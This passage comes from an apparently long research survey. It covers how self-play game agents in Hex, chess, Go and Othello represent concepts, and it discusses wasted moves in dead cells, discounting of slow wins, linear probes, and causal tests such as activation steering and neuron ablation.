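If the loss is the cause, rewarding faster wins should reduce the number of wasted moves, for example by discounting later wins. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) multiplies values in the search by 0.99 for every ply (a single move by either player). In the position with three bridges, the quickest win takes five plies and would be worth 0.99⁵ = 0.951. Wasting one move would make it seven plies, worth 0.932. Small errors in the network's estimates could hide this difference of 0.019. The chess study also discounted its training targets, but its results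 don't show whether either discount helped.

A stronger discount would widen the gap but could also encourage gambling. Even with a discount of 0.99 per ply, an agent would prefer an 85% chance of winning in five plies and a 15% chance of losing in five to a certain win in 41. An agent that took such gambles would finish games sooner but lose some it could have won.

*A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) uses a different method for a version of Go on a 7×7 board. Its network estimates the chance of winning within d moves, for every d from 1 to 30. A win on the eighth move counts as a success only for d = 8 and above. The search can then aim for a win within a chosen number of moves.

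Lovering and colleagues inferred from the training loss why the agent plays in dead cells, but they didn't train an agent with a different loss. Training two Hex agents that differed only in whether the loss favoured quick wins would test their explanation. If the agent trained to win quickly still played in dead cells, the loss couldn't be the whole explanation.

### When is a wasted move a mistake?

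In the position with three bridges, a move to a dead cell would break Seymour's rule. MoHex's solver would count it as correct because Black would still be winning, but the Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used would count an unnecessary delay as a miss. A researcher therefore has to choose a standard before counting mistakes.

Hayward's *Good Pass Moves in No-Draw HyperHex* gives a way to measure how much a wasted move matters. If a player can win by moving next, their pass-value is the largest number of free moves the opponent could make, anywhere on the board, and still leave that player with a winning move. If the player can't win even by moving next, their pass-value is the negative of the opponent's. A good move raises a player's pass-value, and a wasted move leaves it unchanged.

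The 5×5 game from earlier shows how this works. Black has stones at (4,3) and (2,4), and White has one at (3,1).

- If White plays (1,1), Black's pass-value is 1. Black could let White have one free move anywhere and still win, but with two free moves White would take (3,3) and (3,4) and win. Black can therefore afford to waste a move at (5,3).
- If White plays (3,3) instead, Black's pass-value is 0, so wasting a move at (5,3) loses.

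Hayward also shows that a player with a positive pass-value may have no good move. In one Hex position, Black has a pass-value of 1, and White has two separate ways to win if given two free moves. Any black move leaves at least one of them intact, so the pass-value stays at 1. A player can't always follow the advice never to waste a move, at least by this definition. But a player who isn't ahead always has a good move.

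### How to tell indifference from ignorance

Lovering and colleagues conclude that their agent is sometimes "either blind or agnostic" to a winning move. Similarly, it could be playing in dead cells either because it fails to recognise them or because it has no preference for avoiding them. The weaker probe results for these cells fit both explanations.

A researcher could separate them by building pairs of positions like the two on the 5×5 board. Both positions in a pair would have the same dead or captured cell, but Black would have a move to spare in only one.

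| | Black can waste a move and still win | Black loses by wasting a move |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recognises the cell but is indifferent | May play there | Avoids it |
| Agent doesn't recognise the cell | May play there | May play there and lose |

An agent could still avoid the dead cell just because it found a winning move, so its losing moves would be more informative. Suppose a position has 50 empty cells, of which five are winning moves and three others are dead. If the agent chose its losing moves at random, about 7% of them (3 out of 45) would be in dead cells. A much lower share across many positions would suggest that it recognises dead cells.

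The games that Lovering and colleagues generated could provide some of this evidence. A solver could check whether each move to a dead cell gave up a win. If nearly all of these moves came when the result was already settled, indifference would be the better explanation. Moves by the losing side would count as well, since that side has nothing to gain under the training loss once every move loses.

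Indifference can't explain all of an agent's errors. The main agent gave up a won position in every game it lost as Black against MoHex. Kong and colleagues found many more errors of this kind in Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a rectangular grid and try to avoid a poisoned corner. On a 9×10 board, their standard AlphaZero agents chose a winning move only 60.9% of the time when one was available. The solver counted every winning move as correct, however long the win took, so a preference for slow wins can't explain the other 39.1%.

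A different test would avoid the question of why the agent chose a move. The tester would fill two dead cells in a position, one with a black stone and the other with a white stone, and then swap the stones. The swap can't change who wins, because both cells are dead. If the network detects that they are dead, its value estimate and its ratings of the remaining moves should barely change. Swapping two stones in live cells should usually have a larger effect. The test should use positions that the network rates as close, because in a clearly won game its value estimate would stay near 1 whichever stones were swapped.

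## What does Hex allow that chess, Go and Connect Four do not, and do its findings recur there?

Hex combines features that the other games offer separately. Researchers can get exact values for a whole game on a board that is still hard to play, change the board's size without changing the rules, and check for many of the named patterns with a program. However, Connect Four has a faster oracle, and chess and Go have far more recorded games.

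### How the games compare

| | Exact values | Board size | Named concepts | Human games and commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Every opening up to 9×9, and late positions on larger boards | Any | Many have exact definitions and proofs | Few |
| Connect Four | Every position on the standard 7×6 board | Any | A few, mostly about which row a threat is in | Little commentary |
| Chess | Every position with up to seven pieces | Fixed | Many, but often a matter of judgement | Over a billion games and a large literature |
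| Go | Square boards up to about 5×5 | Any | Many, from exact to vague | Many games, thousands with commentary |

Böck (2025, *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*) built a table that gives the result of every position on the standard Connect Four board. The 89.6 GB table took a single processor core 47 hours to produce. It is public, as *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) notes, so a researcher can grade a million moves by looking them up, whereas a Hex solver must work through each position. But a Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from, so a random player finds a best move at least one time in seven, compared with one time in 63 in the Hex bridge test.

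In chess, exact values are known only for endings. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes tables that cover about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces and take up 18.4 TB. In one of these positions, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. Lichess has since added tables for some eight-piece endings, but a programmer writing in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* doesn't expect a complete set before the end of 2030. A game starts with 32 pieces, so the tables can't settle whether an opening move was a mistake. They are still useful for studying errors in endings, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used such tables to judge moves from databases of millions of human games.

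Go, like Hex, has the same rules on a board of any size, but Müller (2024), in *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)*, still listed solving the 6×6 board as a goal. Opening books made with KataGo exist for 6×6 and 7×7, but they rely on the engine's evaluations rather than a proof.

Chess researchers can take their examples from real play because so many human games are available. By 2020, people had played over a billion games on Lichess and were adding more than a million a day, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Lovering and colleagues had to generate their Hex boards with a program. They point out that human games aren't ideal either, because human games, like generated boards, differ from the positions an AlphaZero agent encounters in training.

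### What AlphaZero learned about chess

At about the same time as the Hex study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed a much larger network, with 20 blocks of layers and 16,384 activations per block. The researchers calculated the value of each concept in positions taken from 100,000 human games. Some concepts were scoring terms from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluated positions with hand-written rules. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has a bishop on each colour of square.

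They trained a linear probe for every concept at every block and at many checkpoints, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. Many of the concepts are numbers, so they scored these probes with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

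Probes could read many concepts from the network as training progressed. After 64,000 of the million training steps, they predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth block. A probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from block to block throughout the network, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead without search. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, remained hard or impossible to read.

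The basic Hex finding therefore recurs in chess, where an agent that learns only from self-play also comes to encode concepts that people use. The timing is harder to compare. The chess agent's encoding of many concepts began to improve around step 32,000, about 3% of the way through training, while the Hex agent's test results began to improve about halfway. These fractions depend on when the researchers chose to stop training, which can be long after an agent has stopped improving much. McGrath and colleagues also left search out of their analysis, so their results can't show whether search finds chess concepts before the network does.

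Lovering and colleagues see the same layer pattern in the chess plots as in Hex. By their reading, probes detect check, a short-term concept, best in later layers, and material imbalance, a long-term concept, best in earlier layers. They call this classification informal, and they don't mention a plot that doesn't fit it. Threats are usually short-term, but the probe for them peaked in early layers and did much worse in later ones.

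McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that the network may use the fading concepts in an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The chess plots also compare different concepts, whereas the Hex study compared two versions of the same pattern. A closer chess equivalent would compare positions where a single pattern, such as a fork, wins at once with positions where it doesn't yet matter.

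### Using commentary as labels in Go

Some Go terms are too vague to define in a program, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used people's written comments on positions. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for other players. The 9,524 games on the full-size board had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

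Each Go position had two kinds of label. One recorded whether a program found a cut, eye, ladder or wall on the board, and the other recorded whether the comment on the position used any of 30 common Go terms. Probes were then trained on two networks, one that had learned from human games and one that had learned by self-play.

Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random position with the label above a random one without the label. Guessing scores 0.5. Probes for the patterns found by program averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, and probes for the words averaged 0.68 and 0.70. The pattern probes scored highest in early layers and the word probes in later ones.

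This looks a little like the Hex result, since what is visible on the board comes first and what matters to the game comes later. But the word labels are much noisier. Commentators often discuss things that haven't happened and don't mention things that both players can see. A probe can also predict some words without detecting any pattern. It scored about 0.85 on "fuseki", which means the opening, and could get much of that score from the number of stones on the board.

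"Wall" appears in both the board labels and the comment labels, and a commentator is more likely to mention a wall that matters. Comparing the best layer for each kind of "wall" label would match the Hex study more closely.

### Do human concepts fade as a network gets deeper?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the Hex study. They examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search and was trained on Stockfish's evaluations rather than by self-play.

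Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18 for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions sorted by theme. Probes identified the themes with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically 50–65% by layer 15. They conclude that the layers closest to the final move represent chess in an "alien" way.

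But the six chess themes are mostly long-term, and long-term concepts in Hex were also harder to read in the final layers than in the middle ones. In both networks, therefore, long-term concepts become harder to read towards the output, though this happens earlier in the chess network.

The two studies' probes also read different parts of the network. The Hex probes read a whole layer. The chess transformer processes a position as 79 tokens, the last of which is for a move, and two of the three types of chess probe read only the activations at that last token. By the later layers, those activations may hold little beyond what the network needs to judge the move. The third type read every token and also showed a decline, but its highest accuracy in the main comparison was 67%, so it was a poor detector even at its best. The chess study also reports plain accuracy, with no shuffled control.

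Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, had already tested AlphaZero on the same collection of positions with a very similar method. In the last layer before the network splits into policy and value, their probes ranked a position with the theme above one without it 92% of the time. In the policy part, they still did so 90% of the time. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the 92% figure corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. Strong chess networks therefore don't always lose these themes in their later layers, and the decline in the transformer may come from its design, its training or where it was probed.

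Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the probes worked in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each theme. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions for every theme, and the researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8.

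The drop could have other causes. The new positions came from different games and annotators, so the labels may not mean quite the same thing. Training on Chess960 alone often gave even lower accuracy, but 240 positions are very few for a probe with 1,024 activations as input.

Hex would allow a cleaner version of this test. A researcher could train a probe to detect bridges in positions from ordinary self-play, then test it on positions from games that began with several random stones. A bridge is defined the same way in both, so a drop in accuracy couldn't come from a change in the labels.

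### Concepts that people haven't named

A probe can only look for concepts that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues tried to find new ones in AlphaZero's chess network.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that the search chose and a worse line that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two, by finding the vector with the smallest total weight ‖v‖₁ such that

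v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected lines. If the search prefers one line because of some concept, v may represent that concept.

The researchers kept a direction found this way only if an earlier version of AlphaZero improved more when taught with examples of the concept than with random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

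Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

All four players improved. Their percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for three of them and 16 for the fourth, which would mean their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned to predict its style.

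In Hex, researchers could use a solver to find 9×9 positions with only one winning move, then check whether studying a concept helps people, or a weaker network, to find that move. They could also take the boards that score highest for a new concept and look for a shared arrangement of stones and empty cells. If a solver proved that this arrangement guarantees a connection, the concept would be a new template, valid on any board with room for it. Fabiano and Hayward's computer-generated patterns show that some useful patterns have no names, at least for dead and captured cells.

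### Causal experiments that Hex could repeat

Schut and colleagues also tested whether concepts affect AlphaZero's moves. When they pushed the network's activations towards a known concept, it solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was greatest for the concepts that their probes detected most accurately.

But Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) conclude in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that the accuracy of a linear probe is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They trained versions of Stockfish's neural network without any positions that contained a chosen concept, then measured how much strength each version lost in games and probed it for the missing concept. One concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, was a decoy they expected to be irrelevant.

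The same experiment would be difficult with bridges, because almost every Hex position contains one, but a researcher could leave out positions with a trapezoid. They could then use a solver to count how many more wins the agent gave up when it needed a trapezoid, which would be a more specific measure than a loss of Elo.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found another gap between what probes detect and what a network uses. Probes could decode the opponent's future moves from the network's activations. But activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a slightly different position, gave no conclusive evidence that this information affected the network's choice of move.

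A chess network can compute the right move in an intermediate layer and still output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They passed the activations from each earlier layer directly to the output, skipping the later layers, to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer picked the solution but the final layer didn't.

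The network usually replaced a check, a capture or a sacrifice with a quieter move. To find out why, the researchers measured how much each layer favoured a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, which leads from position s to s′. Later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best setting solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. This is strong evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the errors, although the researchers don't know how the network implements it.

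Exact win/loss labels would make the result easier to interpret. The alternatives to a chess puzzle's solution are much worse, but they don't always lose, so the network may sometimes have rejected the solution without losing the game. On a 9×9 Hex board, a solver could identify the cases where the network switches from a winning move to a losing one.

The method could also help explain why the Hex agent plays in dead cells. A researcher could add up the probability that each layer assigns to these cells in positions where a wasted move loses. If the total fell in the middle layers and rose again near the output, the network probably detected the dead cells but then lost or overrode that information. If the total never fell below the level for other losing moves, the network probably didn't detect them.

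*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an experiment that could test for a single concept. In Othello, a line of discs in any direction can make a move to a given square legal. The researchers identified neurons that respond to one such line and switched them off. If those neurons represent that line, the network should give the move a lower probability when that line makes it legal, but not when a different line does.

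In Hex, a researcher could build two boards on which the same cell is the only winning move, but where it completes a bridge on the first and connects a stone to the edge on the second. Switching off the neurons that respond to bridges should make a network miss the move on the first board but not on the second. On both boards, the move would block an opponent who was about to win, so a general tendency to block couldn't explain the difference.
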